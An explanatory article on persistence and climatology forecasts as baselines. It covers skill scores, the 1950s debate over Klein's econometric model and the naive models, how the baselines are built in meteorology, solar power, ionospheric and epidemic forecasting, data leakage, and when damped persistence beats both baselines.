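# Persistence and climatology as baselines for short-range forecasts, and where persistence is hardest to beat

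## What persistence and climatology forecasts are, and what skill means

Persistence and climatology are the two simplest ways to forecast a time series, which is a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as daily temperature or weekly hospital admissions. A persistence forecast uses the latest observed value as its prediction. Economists and business forecasters call this the no-change, last-value or naive forecast. A climatology forecast uses a value that is usual for the series, such as the long-run average, the median of a recent window, or the typical value for the same season in past years. The term comes from meteorology, but it applies to any series with a long enough record.

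Forecasters use both rules mainly as baselines for judging more elaborate methods, such as a weather model, an economist's system of equations, or a learned forecaster (a model, from a regression to a neural network, that gets its forecasting rule by fitting to data). Elaborate methods fail this comparison surprisingly often. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, cites a 2014 study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts across multiple businesses did not improve on a no-change forecast.

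### Three forecasts of one series

Here are the temperatures of ten successive days, in degrees Celsius: −1, 8, 12, 13, 18, 10, 16, 19, 23, 24. They come from *Forecast verification*, an online guide to checking forecasts against what happened, by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. One of the guide's calculations assumes a climatological temperature of 14 °C, and this section does the same.

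Suppose the temperature was 19 °C on day 8 and is 23 °C on day 9. For day 10, persistence gives 23 °C and climatology gives 14 °C. A third rule, the same-change forecast, is the simplest kind of trend extrapolation. It assumes that the latest change, a rise of 4 degrees, will repeat, so it gives 27 °C. Day 10 then reaches 24 °C, so the error is 1 degree for persistence, 10 degrees for climatology and 3 degrees for the same-change forecast.

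Day 9 is the forecast origin in this example, the time at which the forecaster makes the forecast and after which no data may enter it. The horizon is the time between the origin and the moment in question, here one day. Write y(t) for the value at the origin t, h for the horizon and c for the usual value. The forecasts for time t + h are then:

- persistence: y(t)
- climatology: c
- same-change: y(t) + h × [y(t) − y(t − 1)]

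For example, if the origin is day 8 and the horizon is two days, persistence gives 19 °C for day 10, climatology gives 14 °C, and the same-change rule gives 25 °C.

A forecaster can keep the origin fixed and look further ahead, or keep the horizon fixed and move the origin forward. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* describes both designs. The table below uses the second, with a one-day horizon. It begins on day 3 because the same-change rule needs two earlier values. The last column shows the forecasts the guide lists for the same days.

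| Day | Observed | Persistence | Climatology | Same-change | Guide's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| 6 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| 7 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 17 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| 9 | 23 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 19 |
| 10 | 24 | 23 | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Mean absolute error | | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
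| Root mean square error | | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The two bottom rows give the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE). The MAE is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, so errors of 1 and −7 degrees give an MAE of 4. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, which for the same two errors is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. Two errors of 4 degrees would give 4 on both measures, so the RMSE gives more weight to an occasional large miss. Most of the RMSE in the same-change column comes from days 6 and 7, when the rule overshot by 13 degrees as the temperature dropped, then undershot by 14 as it recovered.

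How well persistence does depends on autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself a given number of steps earlier. Correlating each of days 2 to 10 with the day before gives about 0.74, though nine pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate. According to the Glossary of Meteorology, under *Persistence tendency*, successive values of most meteorological elements are positively correlated.

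### Accuracy and skill

An MAE of 2.5 degrees measures accuracy, which is how close the forecasts were to what happened. It does not measure whether the forecaster improved on a simple method. On an island where the temperature hardly changes from day to day, a forecaster might have an MAE of half a degree, one fifth of the MAE in the table. But if repeating yesterday's temperature also misses by half a degree on average, the forecaster has added nothing, and the error is small only because the temperature there is easy to predict.

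Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline. *Forecast verification* gives a general formula that works for any score:

skill score = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

When the score is an error, a perfect forecast scores zero, and the formula reduces to

skill score = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

If a forecast has an error of 8 and the baseline an error of 10, the skill score is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, which means the forecast's error is a fifth smaller than the baseline's. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0. With an error of 12 against the same baseline, the score would be −0.2, and it has no lower limit. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *Skill* allows either the MAE or the RMSE in the fraction, with climatology or persistence as the reference.

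For the guide's forecasts in the table, skill based on the MAE is 1 − 2.5/4.0, or about 0.38, against persistence and 0.46 against climatology. Based on the RMSE, it is 0.40 and 0.51. A skill score is therefore incomplete without its baseline and error measure. These scores also come from only eight days, and the guide warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples.

### What each baseline contains

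A persistence forecast uses the present state of the series but no dynamics, or how one state leads to the next, while a climatological forecast uses only the usual level. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *Climatological forecast* likewise contrasts the statistics of a region with the "dynamical implications of the current conditions".

The table shows how each omission leads to errors. By days 9 and 10 the weather had turned much warmer than usual. Climatology doesn't account for such a change, so it missed by 9 and 10 degrees, while persistence missed by 4 and 1. On day 6 the temperature fell back from 18 °C to 10 °C, and persistence missed by 8 degrees while climatology missed by only 4.

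A model can beat one of these baselines without capturing anything about how the series evolves. During a long warm spell, a model that does little more than copy the last value will score well against climatology. A model may beat persistence only because it pulls every forecast some way towards normal, which helps whenever unusual values tend to fade. A model should therefore at least beat both baselines before we conclude that it has captured how the series evolves.

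Beating both baselines is only a minimum standard. The plain average of the persistence and climatology forecasts in the table has no dynamics in it, yet its MAE is 3.9 degrees, slightly better than persistence at 4.0 and clearly better than climatology at 4.6.

### The naive models in economics

Economists came to use the same kind of test in a dispute over large models. In the 1940s Lawrence Klein of the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago, built a sixteen-equation model of the American economy between the wars. Andrew Marshall, a student in Chicago, tested it on 1946 and 1947, which Klein's data had not covered. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, reported the results and extended the testing.

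Marshall compared Klein's equations with two "naive models". In naive model I, next year's value of a variable equals this year's plus a random disturbance. Naive model II also adds the change from last year to this year. These are the persistence and same-change forecasts with an error term added. Christ noted that Milton Friedman had suggested the same models, though not under that name. *Macroeconometric modeling as a "photographic description of reality"* (Pinzón-Fuchs, 2016), a history of the quarrel between Friedman and Klein, traces the idea to Friedman, who regularly attended the Cowles seminars, and the name to Marshall's master's thesis.

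Marshall calculated the errors of each of Klein's equations in 1946 and 1947 and checked whether they fell inside a tolerance interval, a band wide enough to contain nearly all the errors expected from the naive model. An equation with both errors outside the band failed, and one with a single error outside went on probation. The equations for output, consumer spending and idle cash balances failed by wide margins. The output equation overestimated by 61 billion dollars in 1946 and 38 billion in 1947 (in 1934 prices), when Christ's series put the whole national product at 115 and 103 billion. The consumption equation gave estimates about 15 per cent too low in both years.

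Christ accepted the naive models but objected to how Marshall had applied them. An equation in such a system describes one relation, for example how much households spend at a given income, and income is itself one of the unknowns. To make a forecast, the economist must first solve the whole system so that each unknown depends only on quantities fixed beforehand. Economists call this solved version the reduced form. Its errors are the prediction errors, so they are the ones to compare with a naive model's. The band also favored the equations, because Marshall would reject one only if its errors were about three times the naive model's. Christ wanted to compare the two errors directly.

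Christ made that comparison for 1948, using a revised version of Klein's model with 1946 and 1947 added to the data. Each naive model had a smaller error than the revised model for 7 of 13 variables. The revised model did worse when Christ estimated its reduced form by a different method. Its errors were then larger than those of the no-change model in 15 of 21 comparisons, and larger than those of the same-change model in 13. Yet a separate test showed that all but one of its equations fitted 1948 as well as they had fitted the earlier years. This good fit had not made its forecasts better than those of the naive models, which Christ called "incomparably cheaper".

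Consumption in 1948 was 82.8 billion dollars. The no-change forecast was closest at 81.7, the model predicted 80.2, and the same-change forecast, which assumed the previous year's fall would continue, gave 76.9. The private wage bill rose by about twice its usual annual amount, to 114.7 billion. The same-change forecast was closest at 117.9, followed by the model at 107.6 and no change at 104.7. Christ found roughly this pattern across the variables, with no change beating the model where a variable had moved less than usual and losing to it where the variable had moved more. One would expect this of persistence, but it is of little use in advance because nobody knows which variables will move more than usual.

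Friedman's comment, printed with the paper, is the clearest early account of what a baseline is for. He saw the naive models as a way "to set the zero point, as it were, on the yardstick of comparison", not as serious ways of making predictions. He argued that neither the size of an error nor its percentage could set that zero point. A 2 per cent error is large for a variable that never moves by more than 3 per cent, but small for one that usually moves by 50. Percentages are also arbitrary. If income is known and consumption is ten times savings, a 2 per cent error in consumption is the same mistake as a 20 per cent error in savings.

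Friedman considered no change (naive model I) the natural null hypothesis because it amounts to a theory that no forces for change exist. A model that cannot beat it has captured none of the essential forces and has no value in explaining year-to-year change. He reserved naive model II for models that had already beaten naive model I, to test whether they had captured only long-run growth or the business cycle as well.

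The sharpest disagreement was about policy. Christ had argued that an econometric model might be worth keeping even if it only tied with a naive one, because it could predict the effects of a new policy and the naive model could not. Friedman replied that the naive model also makes a prediction, which is that the policy will have no effect. He called trusting the econometric model's estimates of policy effects "a pure act of faith" until someone produced evidence, because they rest on the same year-to-year changes that the model had just failed to predict. His argument seems right, but it only removes a reason for confidence in the model and doesn't show that the policy predictions are wrong.

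Klein rejected the results. He wrote that the data had to be faulty because they showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent from 1946 to 1947 while employment rose by 2.5 million. He added that one year's test told practically nothing in a statistical sense. He was surely right about that, and Friedman too conceded that one should not generalise far from a single year. Seven wins in 13 is close to a tie when the variables all belong to the same economy in the same year, and Christ claimed no significant difference between the model and its naive rivals.

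Klein also defended his own earlier forecasts of national product, 121.6 billion dollars for 1946 and 104.5 billion for fiscal 1947, as near enough to Christ's figures of 115.2 and 103.3 billion. He gave no baseline, but one can be calculated from the same series. National product was 135.4 billion in 1945, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 20.2 billion in 1946 and, starting from the 1946 figure, by 11.9 billion in fiscal 1947. Klein missed by 6.4 billion and 1.2 billion. Against this baseline his forecasts had considerable skill, though the 1947 result depends on a fall in output that he refused to believe.

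### The two baselines in meteorology

Weather forecasters faced the same difficulty because some places and seasons are much easier to forecast than others. Persistence and climatology suited them as references because neither requires analysis of the weather map. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *persistence forecast* describes persistence as a common standard of comparison, especially for very short-range forecasts.

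Comparisons of persistence and climatology go back almost as far as the quarrel over Klein's model. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, wrote in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) that meteorologists had worked out more than thirty years earlier when each is more accurate, but that this had little effect on how people verified forecasts.

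## Building the baselines from past data

A forecaster has to decide what will stay the same in a persistence forecast and which past values count as usual in a climatology forecast. Both decisions depend on what people already know about the series. A baseline is too easy to beat if it ignores patterns that people can predict without a model, such as July being warmer than January or sunlight fading towards evening.

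### What to hold constant

The table lists five things a forecaster can hold constant. As before, t is the forecast origin, h the horizon and y(t) the latest value. T is the length of a cycle, such as a day or a year, c(t) is the usual value for a given point in the cycle, and s(t) is the sunlight that would reach the ground under a cloudless sky.

| Held constant | Forecast for time t + h | Regularity it accounts for |
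|---|---|---|
| Latest value | y(t) | None |
| Value at the same point of the last cycle | y(t + h − T) | A cycle of known length |
| Departure from normal | c(t + h) + [y(t) − c(t)] | Seasonal or daily changes in what is normal |
| Value one solar rotation earlier | y(t + h − 27.125 days) | The Sun's rotation |
| Share of cloudless-sky sunlight | s(t + h) × y(t)/s(t) | The sun's movement across the sky |

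The last-value forecast needs only one observation. In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) point out that it is often the only option for the next few hours at a site with no measurement history, but that it soon fails on noisy, periodic or trending series.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For monthly sales, the forecast for next December is last December's figure. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, call this rule cyclic persistence and warn that it is sensitive to noise and to shifts in the timing of the cycle. When Easter moves from March to April, for example, a seasonal naive forecast of shop sales puts the holiday peak in the wrong month. If the horizon is longer than one cycle, the value one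 cycle before the target, y(t + h − T), lies after the forecast origin, so the forecaster has to go back two or more whole cycles.

The 2026 paper also blends the two rules. It weights the last value by (1 + ρ)/2 and the value from the previous cycle by (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between values h steps apart at that time of the cycle. The last value gets nine tenths of the weight when ρ is 0.8, and the two values are weighted equally when ρ is zero.

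Holding the departure from normal constant works better than repeating the last value when the season is changing. Suppose the normal temperature is 2 °C on 1 March and 12 °C on 1 May, and this year 1 March is mild at 7 °C. The last-value forecast for 1 May is 7 °C, which is 5 degrees below normal even though 1 March was 5 degrees above it. Keeping the departure of +5 degrees gives 17 °C. However, little of the departure is likely to remain after two months. Damped persistence keeps only a fraction of it and would give a forecast between 12 and 17 °C.

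The solar rotation rule is a seasonal naive forecast that uses the Sun's rotation as the season. It suits the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, because a long-lived source of fast wind faces the Earth again about every 27 days. *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters* (Simon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the rule as a baseline alongside the last value and the historical average. The rotation period as seen from Earth is 27.27 days, but the paper used 27.125 days because earlier work had found that the wind's speed and magnetic field correlate best at that lag.

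Solar power forecasters usually hold the ratio of measured to cloudless-sky sunlight constant, and call this "smart" persistence. This assumes that cloudiness stays the same while the sun moves. If a cloudless sky would give 500 watts per square metre at 9 a.m. and the sensor reads 300, the ratio is 0.6. If the cloudless value at noon is 900, the forecast for noon is 540, whereas simply repeating the 9 a.m. measurement would give 300.

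"Smart persistence" has several definitions. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez (2020), in *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images*, report that some authors keep the latest ratio and others average the last h ratios. They themselves averaged the last n ratios and chose the best n for each horizon. A skill score against smart persistence is therefore hard to interpret unless the author gives the formula.

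### Which past values count as usual

The simplest climatology forecast is the mean of the whole record. It is the right choice when the series has no seasonal cycle and successive values are unrelated. For a seasonal series, the forecaster can average the same calendar date over past years, but these averages are noisy. If the temperature on a given date varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, a 30-year average has a standard error of 4/√30, or about 0.7 degrees. The averages therefore jump from one day to the next for no physical reason.

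A smoothing window reduces this noise. The forecaster averages over all past years and all days within w days of the date. With w = 7, each normal uses 15 times as many values, but they reduce the noise less than independent values would, because neighbouring days tend to be alike. Too wide a window flattens the seasonal peaks. If the normal temperature follows a smooth wave reaching 10 degrees above and below the annual mean, a 15-day window lowers the midsummer normal by about 0.03 degrees, and a 61-day window lowers it by nearly half a degree.

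A forecaster can also use the median instead of the mean, but "rolling median" can refer to two different baselines. On 1 March, it could mean the median of the last 27 days, which describes this February. If the winter has been mild, this median will be mild too, so it reflects some of the present state of the series, though it lags behind the season. It could also mean the median of the 1 March values from the last 27 years, which describes a normal 1 March. This median follows the season but contains no information about this winter.

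A median or mean over recent days is a compromise between persistence and climatology, and a longer window brings it closer to climatology. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez make the same point about their average of n ratios, which is ordinary persistence when n is 1 and approaches climatology as n grows. At seven sites in south-eastern South America, the best n rose with the forecast horizon, and beyond 4 hours 20 minutes the long-run mean did better than any short average.

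Exponential smoothing makes the compromise without a sharp cut-off. It gives the latest value a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. In the 2022 benchmark paper, Voyant and colleagues set α equal to the correlation between successive values, so α needs no tuning.

### How a rolling median behaves

This series of nine successive values has one spike: 12, 13, 12, 14, 40, 15, 16, 17, 18. Persistence gives 18 for the next value, the mean gives 17.4 and the median gives 15. If the 40 had been a 15, the mean would have been 14.7 and the median still 15. The median is the middle value in sorted order, so it doesn't matter how far the largest value lies above the rest. The spike doesn't affect the persistence forecast either, but only because it is over; if the 40 had come last, persistence would have predicted 40.

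The drawback of this stability is that the median lags when the series has a trend. In a steady climb from 10 to 18, the median of the nine values is 14, the value four steps before the origin. In general, a trailing median of n values on a steady trend equals the trend's value (n − 1)/2 steps before the origin. If the series rises by b per step, the median's forecast for h steps ahead is too low by b × [h + (n − 1)/2], while persistence is too low by only b × h. When forecasting tomorrow, a 27-day median is 14 days behind the trend, and persistence is one day behind. A trailing mean has the same lag as the median.

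OpenSTEF (2025), a software package for forecasting energy use, includes a forecaster based on the median of the last few time steps. Its documentation recommends the method for signals that change slowly under a lot of noise and for signals that switch between steady states for unknown reasons, such as waste heat from a factory. The median moves to a new level only after the signal has stayed there for several steps, so a blip does not change the forecast.

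The choice between mean and median should also match the error measure: the median minimizes total absolute error, and the mean minimizes total squared error. Raising a constant forecast slightly increases the absolute error for every value below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every value above it, so the total is lowest when equally many values lie on each side. With squared error, the same small change affects each value's error roughly in proportion to its distance from the forecast, so the total is lowest when the distances above and below have equal sums, which happens at the mean.

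For the nine values with the spike, the median has a mean absolute error of 4.4 and the mean has one of 5.1. The mean does better on root mean square error, with 8.2 compared with 8.6 for the median. A median baseline is therefore slightly too easy to beat when a model is scored on squared error, and so is a mean baseline when the model is scored on absolute error.

### Rolling medians of the ionosphere

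Radio engineers routinely use medians of this kind for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. It bends shortwave radio signals back to the ground, which lets aircraft communicate over oceans, and it delays signals from navigation satellites. Two common measures of its state are foF2, the highest frequency that its main layer reflects straight back down, and total electron content, the number of free electrons along a signal's path. Both follow a strong daily cycle, so forecasters take a separate median for each hour of the day.

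A 2023 recommendation of the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, provides formulas for the monthly median of foF2 and related quantities for long-term planning. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Ionospheric Monthly Medians Autoscaled* supplies observed monthly medians from Australian records. The bureau uses these medians to calculate its own index of ionospheric conditions. A calendar-month median is complete only when the month ends, so a forecaster who needs an up-to-date value has to use a window that moves forward every day.

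For aviation alerts, forecasters compare the highest usable radio frequency after a magnetic storm with its median over a moving 30-day window, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Space weather advisories* (2023). A fall of 30 per cent triggers a moderate alert, and a fall of 50 per cent triggers a severe one. If the median were 20 megahertz, the thresholds would be 14 and 10 megahertz.

Borries and Badeke (2017), in *A demonstration of median values applied for forecast of Total Electron Content*, tested the 27-day median as a forecast 24 hours ahead. They found that it worked well in quiet conditions but was less accurate during storms, for which they proposed a separate model. A storm of a few days barely changes a 27-day median, so the median still reflects quiet conditions and forecasts a disturbed day poorly.

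The window is 27 days long because that is about one solar rotation, so each side of the Sun has roughly equal weight and the effect of rotation largely cancels. The same reasoning applies to other cycles. A disease count that always dips at weekends needs a window of 7 or 14 days, because a 10-day window would contain two weekends on some days and one on others.

### Adding a range of uncertainty

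Many models give a range or a full set of probabilities, and a baseline needs the same if the comparison is to be fair. In American epidemic forecasting, the standard baseline comes from the forecast hubs, projects that collect and score weekly forecasts from many teams. Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, applied it to West Nile virus in Arizona, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) describes a version that simulates 10,000 possible futures. The recipe has four steps:

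1. List every change from one week to the next in the record so far.
2. Add the negative of each change to the list.
3. For each simulated future, draw one change at random for every week ahead and add the changes to the last value.
4. Read the range off the simulated values, replacing any negative counts with zero.

The changes between the nine values above are +1, −1, +2, +26, −25, +1, +1 and +1. Their median is +1, so without the second step the central forecast would be 19, which continues the recent rise. Adding the negatives makes the list symmetric about zero and brings the central forecast back to 18. For one step ahead, the middle half of the simulated values runs from 17 to 19. The single spike greatly widens the rest of the range, putting a quarter of the simulated values at least 25 units from the forecast.

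Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked the hub baseline's ranges against weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. The 50 per cent ranges contained 51 per cent of the outcomes, but the 95 per cent ranges contained only 88 per cent. Two weaknesses in the method could explain the shortfall. It draws each week's change independently, although in an epidemic rises tend to follow rises. It also cannot draw a weekly change larger than any in the record, and a new wave may well bring one.

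A forecaster can avoid assuming independence by measuring past errors directly at each horizon. *Introducing the flatline forecaster*, a software guide from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, describes a program that does this. For a forecast five days ahead, the program measures how far each past value was from the value five days later, separately for each state, and bases the forecast range on those differences.

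Split-conformal prediction makes the same idea into a rule with a guarantee. The forecaster collects n past errors from data not used to fit the forecast, ignores their signs and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a 90 per cent range, the half-width is the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than that one. A 95 per cent range needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer the required position would be past the end of the list.

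*Report the Floor* (2026) builds such ranges around both the last value and the seasonal naive forecast. A third version uses whichever of the two had smaller past errors at each horizon. These baselines suit the method because they need no fitting, so almost every past value can supply an error. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) counts the errors available in a set of monthly series with 66 values each. For a forecast one month ahead, the last-value method leaves 64 errors for setting the width, while a pretrained network that needs 32 months of input leaves 33.

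The guarantee assumes that the order of the errors carries no information. This assumption usually fails in a time series, because large errors come in clusters, but the ranges can still work well on average. *pyconformal* (2026) tested them on births, electricity use and a river, with 1,500 successive forecast origins for each series. The 90 per cent ranges around naive forecasts contained between 90.8 and 91.3 per cent of the outcomes. These figures are averages over long periods, and ranges with the right average coverage can still be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

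At each origin, the *pyconformal* test also used only those forecasts whose outcomes were already known. The error of a seven-day forecast is unknown until seven days after its origin, so including the last six days' forecasts would have let in values from the future.

### Mistakes in construction

Data leakage is the use of information from after the forecast origin. It is easy to overlook in a baseline because baselines seem too simple to get wrong. The most common case is a climatology that includes the test period. Suppose a forecaster estimates the normal for a date from ten years of data, and the values in different years are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error is 0.9σ² if the ten years include the one being forecast, and 1.1σ² if they are all earlier. The leak therefore lowers the baseline's expected squared error by 18 per cent, which makes the model's skill come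 out too low.

A centred window has the same problem. *Multi-instrument constraints on a hemispherically asymmetric positive ionospheric storm* (2026) measured a November 2025 storm against the median of the 27 days centred on it. This is sensible for describing a storm afterwards, but a forecaster has to use a trailing window because the last 13 days of a centred one have not happened yet.

Leakage can also favour the method under test. Simon and colleagues predicted the solar wind by finding past periods that resembled the present and seeing what followed them. Their forecast origins were all in 2004 and 2005, but the search included data from after each origin, up to August 2009. This may be acceptable for studying how predictable the solar wind is, but persistence used no data from after the origin. Oshinubi and colleagues also gave two of their models the weather that actually occurred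 during the forecast period, which they acknowledge is an idealised best case.

Tuning a baseline on the data used for scoring is a milder form of leakage. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez chose their n this way and called it harmless because nobody would use the baseline for real forecasts. The tuning makes the baseline harder to beat, so it doesn't inflate the skill score of a model that beats it. But a model that narrowly loses might still have beaten smart persistence with an n chosen from earlier data, the only data a forecaster would have had at the time.

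The latest value also causes problems, because agencies often publish figures late and revise them afterwards. If the newest figure is a week old, the baseline for next week must start from that figure and span two weeks. A baseline rebuilt later from the finished record will start from a more recent and more fully revised value than any forecaster had. The example in the CMU Delphi guide makes forecasts from 31 December 2021 with a data file dated 31 May 2022, so the file already includes any corrections made in those five months. That does no harm in a tutorial, but a fair test needs the file as it stood when the forecast was made.

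Cramer and colleagues found that the hub baseline's largest errors tended to come when a state had just reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, which the baseline then projected forward. The other models mostly avoided these errors, so part of their advantage over persistence in those weeks came from handling bad data better. One remedy is to clean the series first. The software guide *quantile baseline* does so partly by comparing each value with a rolling median, and runs the check twice because outliers close together can look like a trend. But the first week of a real surge also looks like an outlier, so the check may flag it by mistake.

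Long-term trends bias a climatology. If a region warms by 0.03 °C a year, the average of the last 30 years is about 0.5 °C too cool for the coming year, because the middle of the window lies 15.5 years earlier. Leaving the window unchanged for another decade adds 0.3 °C to the error. A model could show skill against this climatology just by predicting slightly warmer weather than it does every day. A shorter window reduces the bias but gives noisier averages. Alternatively, the forecaster can fit a trend to the past values and extend it to the forecast date.

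A persistence baseline's performance can also depend on whether the forecaster holds new cases or the running total constant. Repeating last week's number of new cases predicts the same number again, but repeating the running total predicts no new cases. Oshinubi and colleagues converted human West Nile cases to running totals before applying the hub baseline. All four of their models beat it by a wide margin on human cases, but on mosquito numbers the two models without weather data typically did worse than the baseline. The use of running totals may explain the difference, because a baseline centred on no new cases would be easy to beat in the middle of an outbreak, but the models may also have been better at predicting human cases.

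## Choosing the baseline: when persistence beats climatology and when it does not

The choice between persistence and climatology depends mainly on the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. When the autocorrelation is high, the latest value is a good guide to the future one, which favours persistence. As it falls, climatology becomes the safer guess. If the mean and variance of the series are constant, the changeover comes at an autocorrelation of exactly 0.5.

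### The error of each baseline

Let x be the departure from the usual value at the forecast origin, and z the departure at the time the forecast is for. Each has variance s². Their correlation is r, so the product xz averages rs². The mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) of each baseline follows:

- Climatology predicts no departure, so its squared error is z², which averages s².
- Persistence predicts that the departure will still be x. Its squared error is (z − x)² = z² + x² − 2xz, which averages 2s²(1 − r).
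- Damped persistence predicts wx, where w is a weight. Its squared error averages s²(1 − 2wr + w²). This is lowest when w = r, where it equals s²(1 − r²).

The best weight is therefore the autocorrelation, r. If r is 0.6 and today is 5 degrees warmer than normal, damped persistence predicts 3 degrees above normal. This equals a weighted average of the two baselines, with weight r on the latest value and 1 − r on the normal value. Forecasters also call it a blend, a convex combination or CLIPER, from "climatology" and "persistence".

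The table gives the three errors for s² = 1. The last column shows how much damped persistence improves on the better of the other two.

| Autocorrelation r | Climatology | Persistence | Damped persistence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 9% |
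| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Persistence beats climatology when r, the correlation between values at the start and target times, exceeds 0.5, because its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times that of climatology. At r = 0 its mean squared error is twice that of climatology, because the departures from the mean at the two times are uncorrelated and their variances add.

Damping lowers the MSE of persistence by a fraction (1 − r)/2. The reduction is 25 per cent at the crossover, where r = 0.5, or 13 per cent in RMSE, but almost nothing when r is close to 1. For a very smooth series at a short horizon, plain persistence is as good a baseline as damped persistence and needs no fitting.

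For the ten temperatures used earlier to introduce the baselines, r is about 0.74, so damping should lower the MSE by 13 per cent. The actual reduction is 9 per cent, which takes the RMSE from 4.6 to 4.4 degrees. The two percentages are close for only eight forecasts, although the damping weight was estimated from the same ten days.

### How soon persistence loses

Autocorrelation usually falls as the horizon lengthens. In the simplest case it falls geometrically: if it is a at one step, it is a² at two steps and aʰ at h steps. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, worked out how persistence behaves in a series of this kind. Each departure in red noise is a fixed fraction a of the previous one plus a new random shock. Persistence loses to climatology once aʰ drops below one half, which happens after

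h = ln 2 / ln(1/a)

steps. For a = 0.9 this is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6 steps. At six steps r is 0.53 and persistence has an MSE of 0.94s², just below that of climatology. At seven steps r is 0.48 and the MSE is 1.04s². Damped persistence is well ahead of both at these horizons, with 0.72s² and 0.77s².

The crossover comes much sooner in a less persistent series. It comes after 3.1 steps when a is 0.8. When a is 0.3, it comes after 0.6 of a step, so persistence is already worse than climatology one step ahead.

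Forecasters use the same kind of decay to estimate the sea-surface temperatures needed as input for the operational seasonal forecasts described in Barnston et al. (2010). Outside the tropics, they add last month's departure from normal to the normal for the coming season and let the departure fade with an e-folding time of three months, so about 37 per cent is left after three months. If the autocorrelation decays at that rate, undamped persistence would lose to climatology after about two months (3 × ln 2).

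Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm also split the error of persistence into two parts. Random shocks after the origin contribute s²(1 − r²), and damped persistence has this error too. The other part, s²(1 − r)², arises because departures tend to fade, while persistence holds them constant. Damping removes this second part, which is a quarter of the total at the crossover.

The size of the second part depends on where the series starts. In red noise with r = 0.9, all three baselines make the same forecast and have an MSE of 0.19s² if the series starts at its usual value. If it starts two standard deviations away, the MSE is still 0.19s² for damped persistence, but 0.23s² for persistence and 3.43s² for climatology. The comparison therefore depends largely on unusual periods, and a short test may contain too few of them to show which baseline is better.

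### Murphy's argument for a stricter standard

Allan Murphy's 1992 paper, *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, applied these results to skill scores. Meteorologists generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and they had long known that a linear combination of climatology and persistence was more accurate than either alone. Murphy was surprised that they still used one or the other. He expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if the combination became the standard.

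For example, suppose r is 0.5 and a weather model has an MSE of 0.6s². Its MSE skill score is 0.4 against either climatology or persistence, but falls to 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2 against damped persistence. Damped persistence scores 0.25 against either simpler baseline, so well over half of the model's 0.4 was available from the latest value and the long-run mean.

The choice between persistence and damped persistence matters much less when r is 0.9. A model with an MSE of 0.12s² then has a skill of 0.40 against persistence and 0.37 against damped persistence. Using climatology at this horizon would be a serious mistake, because the same model would have a skill of 0.88.

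Murphy's complaint still applied to river forecasting two decades later. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) surveyed 120 articles on forecasts that give a range of possible river flows. Climatology was the benchmark in 31 per cent of them and persistence in 8 per cent. Another 28 per cent relied on visual comparison, and 19 per cent compared methods with each other without an explicit benchmark. Most evaluations used a single benchmark, a choice that Pappenberger and colleagues judged arbitrary.

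Solar forecasters went further towards what Murphy wanted. In *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019), Dazhi Yang rederived the relation between the three baselines for sunlight and concluded that the choice between them should depend mainly on the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. In *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), he made day-ahead forecasts for 32 sites around the world and recommended the combination of climatology and persistence as the reference, to avoid exaggerating skill.

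### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume a stable mean. If the mean has a trend, persistence can beat climatology even when departures from the trend have low autocorrelation, because the latest value lags behind the trend less than a past average does.

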